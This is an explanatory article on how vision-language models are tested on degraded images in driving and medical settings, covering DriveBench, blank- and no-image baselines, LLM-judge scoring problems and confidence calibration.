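# Corruption robustness of multimodal models in driving and medical imaging

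## How models are tested on degraded images

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Developers have tried using VLMs as driving assistants that describe the road and suggest the next manoeuvre, and to read X-rays, scans and microscope slides. Corruption robustness is how well a model keeps answering correctly when ordinary causes such as fog, blur, sensor noise or file compression degrade the image. It differs from adversarial robustness, which concerns damage that an attacker designs to fool a particular model. Researchers mostly measure corruption robustness by taking a good image with a known answer, degrading it with a program, and asking the model the same question again.

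### From picture to answer

A VLM joins an image encoder to a language model. As *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) outlines it, the encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, called visual tokens. A further step projects these into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then reads the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version as choosing the answer y with the highest probability P(y | i, q), given an image i and a question q.

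The probability a model gives an answer depends on the question as well as the image. If the question is what the car ahead is doing, "going straight" is probably right even without the image, because most cars are going straight most of the time. This expectation is called the language prior. Some answer has the highest probability however little the image contributes, so a model that has not been trained to decline will answer as fluently about a ruined image as about a good one.

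The language model receives an image only as vectors from the encoder, and corruption seems to make the vectors for different things more similar. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of compressed VLMs, cites earlier work on CLIP, a widely used encoder, in which the vectors for different classes of object moved closer together as the corruption got stronger.

In their DriveBench test, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025, *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*) simulate bad weather, water on the lens, dead cameras and transmission errors. A wrong answer in driving can lead to a wrong manoeuvre. Medical images degrade for other reasons. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026, *MedFM-Robust*) note that patients move, low-dose protocols add noise, metal implants cause streaks in CT scans, and laboratories stain their slides differently. A radiologist who sees such an image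 can ask for another, but a VLM that answers without mentioning the problem gives nobody a reason to do so.

### Four versions of the same question

Tests commonly ask a model the same question under several conditions. The clean condition uses the original image. The corrupted condition uses a damaged copy and keeps the wording of the question and the answer options the same. In the blank-image condition, the model receives a black or otherwise empty image, and in the no-image condition, it receives the question without an image.

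Published tests rarely include all four conditions, and their labels can be misleading. Xie and colleagues call one setting "text-only" and "no image", but they gave the models fully black images. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) does remove the image for its baseline, but it has no blank condition.

A blank image and a missing image are different inputs to a model, although neither shows anything. A black image, such as a covered lens would produce, still passes through the encoder and fills the usual places in the sequence. When there is no image, as after a failed upload, those places are absent, and the model may detect that something is missing.

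de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, show how far apart the two results can be. They had VLMs choose driving actions from frames of a simulated highway. SmolVLM, a compact open model, kept the action it had chosen for the real frame in 90% of cases when a plain grey frame replaced the road. When the image was absent, it kept the action in only 10%. A tester with only the no-image result would conclude that SmolVLM depends heavily on what the camera shows, when in fact it depends on there being an image at all. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, the distinction made no difference: it chose STOP on all 144 grey frames, all 144 frames of random noise and all 144 trials without an image.

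A model can score higher or lower with an empty image than with no image. On a test of possessive words in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o scored 70% with no image and 63% with an empty one, while the small model Ovis2-8B fell from 48% to zero. InternVL2.5-4B rose from zero with no image to 14% with an empty one.

Ordinary accuracy scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, even when the picture is missing and refusing is the best possible reply. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) counts how often models explicitly say they cannot answer without the picture. Qwen3-VL-32B never did. Gemma-4-31B did on 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

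Testers also remove the image in different ways, and a no-image score is hard to interpret without knowing which one they used. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that models score higher when the image is removed without notice than when they are told it is missing and instructed to guess. *Learning to Look* (2026) keeps the visual-token positions but bypasses the encoder and fills them with a placeholder, which removes the image without shortening the sequence.

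### Where the severity levels come from

The practice of grading damage by strength comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severities, to photographs from the ImageNet object-recognition set. The paper defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over such damage, as opposed to the worst-case accuracy studied in adversarial research. Ishmam and colleagues later used the five levels to test models that answer questions about images, with a level 0 for the clean original.

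Benchmarks define severity levels differently. Cui and colleagues adjust each kind of damage until the image's structural similarity to the original (SSIM) falls within a target range, from 0.90–0.98 at level 1 to 0.50–0.59 at level 5. Saxena and colleagues use three levels ordered by how bad the image looks, but they find that appearance poorly predicts how much a model's performance drops. On MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, their strongest darkening lowered nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while their mildest glass blur, which mimics the view through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. They suggest that this happens because encoders process images in small patches, so scrambling the detail within a patch does more harm than dimming all of it.

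### What the scores mean

The basic quantities are short formulas:

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions asked
- absolute drop = clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy, in percentage points
- relative drop = absolute drop ÷ clean accuracy
- gain from the image = clean accuracy − accuracy without visual information

Absolute and relative drops in accuracy are easy to confuse in a headline. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 67.0% of medical questions correctly with clean images. Its accuracy fell by 36.1 percentage points when the images were degraded, a relative drop of 54%.

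Accuracy should also be compared with the guessing rate, the score expected from choosing at random (33% with three options, 25% with four). This rate assumes that every option is equally likely to be right, which is often false. In the driving dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 78.6% on a test with a nominal guessing rate of 25%. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions for their own benchmark. The answer format can also give away the correct answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a five-option task with a fixed layout, where guessing should score 20%. The guessing rate is best read as the lowest score a model could get without seeing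 the image, while the blank and no-image conditions measure the score it actually gets.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions about road scenes and scores 60% with clean images, 58% with fogged images and 57% with black images. Fog lowers the score by only two points, or 3.3% in relative terms, but this doesn't show that the model is robust to fog, because it scores almost as well when it can't see the scene at all.

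But the model got 570 questions right even when the images were black, perhaps from hints in the wording, such as which camera an object appeared in. Fog could hardly affect those 570 answers, since they didn't depend on the image. Clear images added only 30 correct answers, or three percentage points, and fog removed two of those points. Saxena and colleagues divide the absolute drop by the gain and call the result relative corruption error, which is 67% here.

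Even that figure is uncertain, because with 1,000 questions each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so differences of two and three points are close to noise. The test had almost no room to show harm from fog, so it provides no evidence of robustness and little evidence of fragility.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the same model declines half the questions when no image is attached and scores 30%, the gain from adding the image becomes 30 points. The same two-point drop is then only 7% of the gain, even though the model handles fog no differently. Real scores can shift this way. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of questions sent without their image and 38% of questions sent with it.

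Published results show why the ratio is useful. Saxena and colleagues found that images raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test of college-level reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with clean images, 7.1 points more than it scored without images. The most damaging corruption lowered its score by 7.4 points, erasing the entire gain. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B lost more on MMBench, 29.4 points at worst, but kept more than a third of its gain from images.

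An average score can hide two further problems. On a test of 1,000 questions, a two-point drop could mean that 20 answers went from right to wrong, or that 120 did while 100 others went from wrong to right. Saxena and colleagues therefore also count the answers that flip from right to wrong. The second problem is that some models change their answers even when the image stays the same. De Curtò and colleagues sent every frame twice and found that Kimi-K3, in the configuration they used, gave the same answer both times for only 21% of frames. They write that without this check they would have classified the model as using the image.

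A large gain shows that the image matters to a model's answer, but it cannot show that the model used the right part of the image. The models that Lan and colleagues tested fell to near chance on yes/no questions about objects when the image was removed, so they were using it. But when the researchers replaced the object they were asking about with an unrelated one, the models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently because of the surrounding scene.

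### Three things that damage can do to a question

All of these formulas compare answers with a fixed key, which is fair for some questions but not others. If a car's front camera records a foggy frame, the correct answer to whether the road is a motorway or a city street is the same as on a clear day. But the correct answer to a question about safe speed is now lower, and it may be impossible to tell whether someone is standing at the far crossing.

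Compression is the clearest example of image damage that leaves the correct answer unchanged. A chest X-ray saved as a smaller file shows the same anatomy, so a good model should give the same answer as before until the compression hides the finding. Up to that point, the absolute drop in performance is a valid measure of how poorly the model handles the damage.

When corruption changes the correct answer, scoring against the original answer can penalise a model for being right. A driving model should slow down in thick fog, but under a key written for the clear frame it loses a point for doing so and gains one for recommending its clear-weather speed. General benchmarks have a similar problem. The scoring formula of Saxena and colleagues keeps the original answer for every altered image, including mirrored images, which swap left and right, and colour-inverted ones, which turn white objects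 black. On MMBench, models lost 6.9 points to mirroring and 10.1 to inversion, and some of each loss may come from models that described the altered image correctly.

When altering an image changes the correct answer, researchers can work out the new answer by rule. De Curtò and colleagues reflected their highway frames across the lane axis, so a correct answer of LEFT should become RIGHT. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose LEFT on 50 of the original frames but did not choose RIGHT on any of their reflected copies.

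When damage makes a question unanswerable, a model should abstain, meaning decline to answer, or in a vehicle, act cautiously. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because a lucky guess scores a point and an abstention scores nothing. Agreement with the answer given on the clean image is no better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B switches to STOP on every blank frame, which is arguably what a passenger would want, but its resulting agreement of just 40% makes it look fragile. Some testers avoid the problem by leaving such images out. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses the ImageNet-C corruptions, drops severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

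Some tests add an "unknown" option and count how often models choose it. In a test by Lan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of images that were three-quarters noise, but for only 5% of images with three-quarters of their area blacked out, and almost never when there was no image. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, almost never chose it under any condition.

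## DriveBench: driving questions asked over corrupted camera frames

DriveBench, by Xie and colleagues, tests 12 VLMs on the same driving questions in 17 settings: the original camera frames, 15 kinds of corruption, and black frames. Xie and colleagues concluded that the models often build plausible answers from general knowledge or from hints in the question. Later work has mostly interpreted the result the same way. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, cites DriveBench for the finding that driving VLMs rely heavily on language priors once the image degrades.

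The full tables show more mixed results. On questions about what another road user is doing, half of the models score about the same with black frames as with clear ones, while the other half score far lower with black frames. On other tasks, different models fall into each group.

### Two hundred moments of driving

DriveBench takes its frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from cars with six cameras, and its questions from DriveLM, which adds questions and answers to nuScenes scenes. Xie and colleagues took 200 keyframes (single moments) from DriveLM's training set. Each keyframe has six camera views, which makes 1,200 images. The benchmark includes one clean copy of each image and one copy for each corruption, for a total of 19,200. With only one copy per corruption, DriveBench can't show how scores change as fog thickens or blur gets worse.

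The advertised number of questions is 20,498, but 19,237 of those belong to a second set, which GPT-4 helped to write and which names the corruption or asks about it. (The parts of this set, as the supplement lists them, add up to 19,273, so there is a small slip somewhere.) Xie and colleagues use it to study whether models recognise damage. The clean, corrupted and blank scores rest on the other 1,261 questions:

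- Perception has 400 questions, half of them multiple-choice questions about how an object is moving and half open questions about which objects matter.
- Prediction has 61 open questions about what will happen next, such as which object the driver should notice first.
- Planning has 600 open questions about which actions would be safe or could cause a collision.
- Behaviour has 200 multiple-choice questions about the car's own steering and speed.

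Each DriveBench accuracy figure below is based on 200 questions, so one question changes it by half a percentage point. A score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the prediction scores are even less reliable.

Some questions in DriveLM are hard to answer from one moment of video, because a car about to turn can look exactly like a car going straight. Xie and colleagues removed cases that depended on a long stretch of time, a faint turn signal or a half-hidden vehicle. According to their January 2025 preprint, they also favoured items GPT-4o could interpret correctly. That choice should have raised GPT-4o's score on clean frames relative to black ones, so it is even odder that the two scores were equal. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a newer driving model, reports more broadly that many reference answers in driving question sets cannot be inferred from the images.

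The 12 models, from 2023 and 2024, are GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models, and two models fine-tuned for driving, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins. DriveLM-Agent was trained on DriveLM's nuScenes data, which may include some of these questions because the 200 keyframes come from the training set.

All models received the same prompt. It describes the model as a driving assistant that is given up to six camera images, and instructs it to choose an option and explain the choice. The prompt has no instructions for unreadable images, and the multiple-choice questions have no "cannot tell" option.

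### How the damage is made

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Weather and lighting | Brightness, dark, snow, fog, rain |
| External disturbances | Water splash, lens obstacle |
| Sensor failures | Camera crash, frame lost, saturate |
| Motion blur | Motion blur, zoom blur |
| Data transmission errors | Bit error, colour quantization, H.265 compression |

All 15 corruptions are made by image-processing programs that run on the clean frame. The dark setting lowers the brightness along a curve and then adds two kinds of noise. Poisson noise imitates the irregular arrival of light at the sensor in low light, and Gaussian noise imitates noise from the sensor's electronics. For rain, the program draws streaks and blurs them in one direction. Snow is made in much the same way, starting from random specks.

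DriveBench simulates water on the lens with transparent round droplets followed by a blur, and a lens obstacle with a randomly placed ellipse that mixes sharp and blurred areas. Two of the sensor failures turn whole frames black, and the third, saturate, makes the colours stronger or weaker. Among the transmission errors, bit error flips data at random, colour quantization reduces the image to a few colour levels, and the H.265 setting applies heavy video compression.

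These recipes reproduce the look of bad conditions more than the physics. The fog program blends cloudy noise over the picture, and the supplement describes no adjustment for distance, although real fog hides a far car before a near one. Similarly, darkening a daytime photograph doesn't add the headlights that would be on at night. The corruptions do hide important details, though, since people in a small trial were much less accurate on the corrupted frames.

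The reference answers for speed also still come from the clear road, even under simulated snow.

In one printed example, the corruption supplied the answer. Given a frame with motion blur, GPT-4o predicted that the car was "driving fast". Blur is a reasonable cue for speed, but a program had added this blur. The reply scored 100 out of 100 because the reference answer also happened to be "fast".

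### Scores with clear, damaged and black frames

The table gives accuracy on the 200 multiple-choice perception questions, from the supplement by Xie and colleagues. Each question has three options (going ahead, turning left, turning right), so random guessing would score 33% on average. But "going ahead" is correct for half of the questions, so a model that always chose it would score 50%.

| Model | Clean | Fog | Dark | Bit error | Black |
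|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 51.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Dolphins | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 44.5 | 34.5 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 23.0 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 52.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 19.0 |
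| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 33.0 | 36.0 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 23.5 |

GPT-4o answered 118 questions correctly with clear frames and 119 with black ones, which is hard to explain if it reads the road from its cameras. But black frames cut Qwen2-VL-72B's correct answers from 120 to 47, while the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B lost only five. Altogether, six of the 12 models lost 17 points or more.

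The main paper reports the comparison for only seven models and notes that many of them show no clear drop, though scores for three of the seven collapse. The models it leaves out include InternVL2, Oryx and DriveLM-Agent, which all beat the guessing rate on clean frames and lost at least 17 points on black ones. The main paper alone therefore suggests more strongly than the full set of models does that scores hold up without an image.

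A collapse in accuracy is not enough to show that a model was using its cameras. By the formula for the gain from the image, Qwen2-VL-72B gains 36.5 points, but it beats the constant answer "going ahead" by only 10 points, and no other model beats it by more. Its black-frame score is well below both 50% and the guessing rate, so it was doing something other than guessing. It may have declined to answer, replied outside the three options, or switched to predicting turns, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these.

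The same uncertainty affects the corrupted scores. InternVL2 scored 59.5% in fog and 61.0% in the dark, both slightly above its clean score. It may still have detected the vehicles, or it may answer "going ahead" whenever it receives any image and behave differently only when it receives none. At most 10 points separate the best clean score from the score for always giving the same answer, so the test can barely distinguish a robust model from one that ignores what the image shows.

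Some corruptions do lower scores substantially. Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 33.0% in the dark, though its score in rain rose to 59.0%. LLaVA-NeXT lost 17.5 points to colour quantization and 16 to zoom blur. The largest table in the main paper reports averages over all 15 corruptions, which hide such losses.

We learn less from the behaviour questions, which have four options and so a guessing rate of 25%. GPT-4o scored 25.5% with clear frames and 24.0% with black ones, and a model already at chance on clear frames has little room to get worse. Qwen2-VL-72B rose from 23.0% to 36.5% without the image. DriveLM-Agent, the only model well above chance on clear frames, fell from 44.0% to 25.5%.

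For open questions Xie and colleagues used an LLM judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored each answer out of 100. GPT-4o's prediction answers kept about 96% of their clean score when the frames were black (51.3 against 49.1). InternVL2 gained a little. Four other models lost almost everything:

| Model | Prediction, clean | Prediction, black | Planning, clean | Planning, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 49.1 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
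| InternVL2 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| Oryx | 48.1 | 12.8 | 53.6 | 48.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 45.1 | 4.9 | 31.9 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 49.4 | 5.6 | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 44.3 | 4.7 | 68.7 | 65.2 |

With black frames, Phi-3.5 did equally well on perception questions, but its prediction score fell almost to zero and its planning score rose by 14 points. InternVL2's perception accuracy and planning score fell sharply, but its prediction score did not. The effect of removing the image evidently depends as much on the question as on the model, so it is too broad to say that "VLMs ignore the picture". Planning scores hold up best overall, perhaps because advice to slow down and keep a safe distance suits most roads.

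Corruptions can also affect prediction scores unevenly. Phi-3.5 averages 38.2 over the 15 corruptions, seven points below its clean score, but it scores 9.7 in the dark, 18.0 under colour quantization and 52.2 in rain.

A few of the printed numbers are wrong or at least inconsistent. The main table shows Phi-3.5's behaviour score rising from 37.9 on clean frames to 49.1 on corrupted ones. But its 15 separate scores in the supplement all lie between 36.8 and 39.5, and they average 37.9, the same as the main table's clean score. LLaVA-NeXT's behaviour accuracy on clean frames is 33.5% in one document and 23.0% in the other. These discrepancies don't affect the perception results, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single behaviour score.

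### Where the answers come from when the frame is black

The most obvious way for a model to answer correctly without using the image is to give the most common answer. Most traffic goes straight, so most of the correct answers in DriveLM are that a vehicle is going straight. To see how much a model could learn from this, Xie and colleagues tested DriveLM-Agent on the original, unbalanced data. With normal images, it scored 95.6% on the perception questions, which are about moving vehicles. Its accuracy fell to 64.9% when they replaced the images with black ones, but only to 90.7% when they set the encoder's output to zero, so that no visual information reached the language model.

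"Going straight" also made up 78.6% of the original behaviour answers, but this imbalance was a weak shortcut compared with the serious one in perception. A behaviour answer names a speed as well as a direction, so always choosing "going straight" would probably score far below 78.6%. In the validation set, the most common combination of speed and direction accounts for 189 of 799 cases, or 24%. DriveLM-Agent's results fit this, since its behaviour score fell from 58.8% with normal images to 35.9% with the encoder's output zeroed, far below 78.6%.

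Xie and colleagues resampled the data for DriveBench to reduce the imbalance among answers, but deliberately kept the common answers common to reflect real driving. The remaining imbalance let both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 score exactly 50.0% in all 17 settings by answering "going ahead" to everything. Because their scores never changed, they count as perfectly robust by the usual measure, the absolute drop in score.

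GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B scored above 50% on black frames. Luck may explain some of this, but the questions probably also contain clues. A typical perception question names the camera and gives the object's position, such as (480, 520) in the front view. An object near the middle of the front view is probably a vehicle in the same lane, which is probably going ahead. Xie and colleagues plotted Qwen2-VL-7B's black-frame answers by camera and position, and argue from the pattern that the answers come from roughly this kind of guessing. One reply they print bases its answer on the coordinates being near the centre.

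They checked this by replacing the object's coordinates with a red box drawn around it. With black frames, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy then fell from 56.5% to 50.0%, because it answered "going ahead" every time. The coordinates had therefore added about 6.5 points, or 13 questions, when the frames were black. With clear frames, accuracy was 56.0% with the box and 59.0% with coordinates.

Without the hint, the image adds 6 points instead of 2.5. That is a fairer measure of what the cameras contribute, but it is still small. Under the 15 corruptions, the score with drawn boxes ranged from 48.5% to 57.0%, so several corruptions, including zoom blur and bit errors, lowered the model's score to that of the constant answer.

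A second check addressed the complaint that nobody can judge motion from a still picture. The researchers added the two previous keyframes to each question. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on clean frames rose from 59.0% to 61.0%, and it scored 51.5% when every frame was black. Xie and colleagues take the black-frame score as proof that the bias persists, which is fair, since the constant answer would score about the same. But the gap between the clean and black-frame scores also grew, from 2.5 points to 9.5. That increase could be partly noise, since there were only 200 questions, and it comes from a single model. Still, it suggests that the single-frame format makes models appear to rely less on camera images than they might in a moving car, where video is always available. The team didn't test the 15 corruptions on the longer sequences because of the cost.

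The third check used a different dataset, BDD-OIA, in which models predict suitable actions for driving scenes. They are scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted actions that are correct with the share of correct actions that the model predicts. Xie and colleagues tested four models with five of the corruptions and report that performance stayed close to the clean level. This was true of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 27.0 on clean frames and between 25.8 and 28.5 on corrupted ones. Its score dropped to 17.6 on black frames, so on this dataset even LLaVA-1.5 was not giving the same answer regardless of the picture.

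Phi-3.5 is a clear exception to their summary. It scored 29.1 on clean frames, 15.7 in snow and 15.4 on black frames, which means that snow removed about 98% of what the image had contributed. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL-7B also scored exactly 15.4 on black frames, perhaps because all three fell back on the same default action. (LLaVA-NeXT scored about that with clear frames too.)

### How the scoring method changes the result

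Most of DriveBench's original questions are open-ended, so the free-text answers need to be graded. Older automatic metrics compare an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. These metrics were designed for translation and summarization.

On planning questions, DriveLM-Agent scores higher than GPT-4o on ROUGE-L with clean frames, 53.1 to 6.5, but the judge scores GPT-4o higher, 75.8 to 68.7. DriveLM-Agent has learned the sentence patterns of the DriveLM answers, while GPT-4o writes long explanations, which lowers its ROUGE-L score. Even with black frames, DriveLM-Agent's ROUGE-L score is 46.8, more than twice what any other model gets with clean ones. Judged by ROUGE-L alone, it would be the best planner in the test and would hardly need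 cameras. Xie and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on the small DriveLM dataset mainly taught the model a template.

The judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, reads only text, so it can't see the frame and has to rely on the prompt. Xie and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping the answer fixed. In one case the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed, but the tested model had recommended slowing down or stopping for a truck. When the prompt contained a marking scheme and the reference answer, the judge gave this reply 86 out of 100, including 35 of the 40 points for predicting the right action. Adding the question to the prompt lowered the total to 65, and adding a description of the object lowered it to 60.

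The extra context helps, but 60 is still a generous score for the wrong manoeuvre. Xie and colleagues used the fullest version of the prompt for their main tables. They found that judging with only the answer and the reference made nearly all the scores alike.

Even with the full prompt, a judge can give many points to a well-written guess about a street that isn't visible in the frame. For multiple-choice answers, 50 of the 100 points go to the correct choice and the other 50 to the explanation, which is graded on identifying the object, locating it, accounting for conditions and reasoning clearly. For open perception answers, 30 points go to brevity, clarity and grammar.

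In one example from the supplement, Qwen2-VL-72B mistook a motorcycle in a clear frame for a stop sign and advised stopping. The reference answer was to carry on, and the judge scored the response 43. Given a black frame, the model suggested there might be a pedestrian and advised slowing down or stopping. The judge scored this response 77 and credited it with identifying the need to stop.

The average scores show this problem too. InternVL2's accuracy on perception questions fell from 56.5% to 23.5% when the frames went black, but its judge score on the same questions rose from 46.6 to 52.5. Its correct choices on black frames would have earned only about 12 points on average, so either the judge gave about 41 of the 50 explanation points for descriptions of a black picture, or one of the printed numbers is wrong. By contrast, LLaVA-NeXT answered 34.5% of the questions correctly on black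 frames, which should be worth at least 17 points under the marking scheme, but its average judge score is only 4.2.

For multiple-choice questions, accuracy is more trustworthy than the judge score, but open questions have only the judge score. Small differences in prediction or planning scores, such as GPT-4o's two-point losses, therefore mean little. The large drops are harder to attribute to careless judging. Qwen2-VL-72B averages 5.6 on prediction, so its answers missed even most of the marks for logic and clear writing that an invented street scene would normally earn. That would fit a model that mostly replied that it could see nothing, in which case the lowest scores in the table went to the most appropriate answers.

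## Later driving tests: newer models, real weather and confidence

The models in DriveBench date from 2023 and 2024, its bad weather is artificial, and its main scores don't account for the models' confidence. Later tests fill these gaps, but none described below fills all three. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Mammen and colleagues, covers newer models and their confidence but still uses artificially corrupted images.

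### Glare, fog, blur and a smeared lens

Mammen and colleagues tested only models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, because a model in a car must answer quickly on modest hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general-purpose models. DriveFusionQA-4B specializes in driving questions, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5-10B mainly plans the car's path but can also answer questions.

The researchers made four damaged copies of every image. In the formulas, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

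- Glare: new value = old value + 255α × exp(−d² / 2r²), capped at 255. Here d is the pixel's distance from a random centre, r is between 150 and 300 pixels, and α is between 1.0 and 1.5.
- Fog: new value = (1 − α) × old value + 255α × M, where M is a cloudy noise pattern with values from 0 to 1, and α is between 0.4 and 0.8.
- Motion blur: each pixel becomes the average of a horizontal row of 15 to 34 pixels.
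- Lens occlusion: a heavily blurred copy of the image fills two to four random ellipses.

The program picks the corruption strength at random for each image, so the scores average over mild and strong corruption and can't show at what strength a model starts to fail.

Glare destroys more information than fog, at least locally. The strongest glare turns everything within about 270 pixels of its centre pure white. The thickest fog still leaves a fifth of the contrast between a car and the road behind it, which an encoder may detect. Like DriveBench's fog, this fog does not vary with distance.

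Two of the four question sets are large enough, and easy enough for the models, to be informative. DrivingVQA comes from French driving-theory tests and has two to four options per question. NuScenes-QA-mini questions cover the presence, number, type and state of objects seen by several cameras, and how the objects compare. The models' answers to these are free-form, and GPT-4 helps judge them. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 DrivingVQA questions and 1,117 NuScenes-QA-mini questions.

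| Model | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, glare | NuScenes-QA-mini, clean | NuScenes-QA-mini, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 56.4 | 42.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 | 52.8 | 44.5 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 45.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 36.4 |

On DrivingVQA, no model lost more than 2.2 points to any of the four corruptions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 12.6 points, or about 140 questions. The other three corruptions lowered it by 1.5 points or less.

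The type of question probably explains much of this. Driving-theory questions are partly about rules, such as who has priority, so a model that has learned the rules can eliminate some options without the image. Counting questions depend on every object being visible. If glare hides one of four parked cars, the answer "three" is wrong, and the rules of the road don't help to correct it. The blurred ellipses preserve an object's colour and rough shape, which may be why Qwen3.5-9B handled them better than glare.

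But the models may also have made little use of the DrivingVQA pictures. If one option is right, guessing would score between 25% and 50%, and the clean scores are between 45% and 56%. Mammen and colleagues report no blank-image or no-image condition, so we don't know how much the images improved scores on either set. The glare patches have a fixed range of sizes in pixels, so they cover more of a small picture than of a large one, and the share covered may also differ between the two sets.

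The other two sets add little evidence about robustness. STRIDE-QA Bench tests estimates of distance and direction, and an answer counts as right if the distance is within 25% and the heading within 10 degrees. The best clean score was 18.1%, which leaves little room for a drop. Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 questions, so Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 42% to 50% under glare is a difference of four answers. Alpamayo's clean score there is 28.9%, which isn't possible if all 50 answers were scored, so some must have been left out.

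### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A model that gets worse in glare is less dangerous if its confidence also drops, because the car can then ignore the model or slow down. Mammen and colleagues measure this in three ways.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, testers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right (70%), then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points.

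The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The model above scores 0.25, which is no better than giving every answer 50% confidence.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 50%, and the example model scores about 58%.

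A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC. If it is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence, its ECE is a perfect zero, but its AUROC is 50% because its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

The next table shows all three on NuScenes-QA-mini, in percent, with the clean value first and the value under glare second.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
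| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.5 → 63.4 | 47.5 → 60.0 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 54.7 → 63.3 | 51.7 → 60.1 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.5 → 40.4 | 30.6 → 40.6 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 19.1 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 29.4 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 23.8 → 22.0 | 27.2 → 28.5 | 61.6 → 54.9 |

If a model is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That would put Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence at about 92% on clean images and 93% under glare, and Gemma4-E4B's at 93% on both. So both models seem to have been about as confident under glare, where they were wrong 70% of the time, as they were on clean images.

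Glare harmed DriveFusionQA-4B in a way that its accuracy and ECE did not show. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 36.4%, a gain of only 12 right answers that is well within noise, and ECE improved slightly. But AUROC fell from 61.6 to 54.9, so the model's confidence became little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score also worsened, to 28.5, while a constant confidence of 36% would have scored better, at 23.

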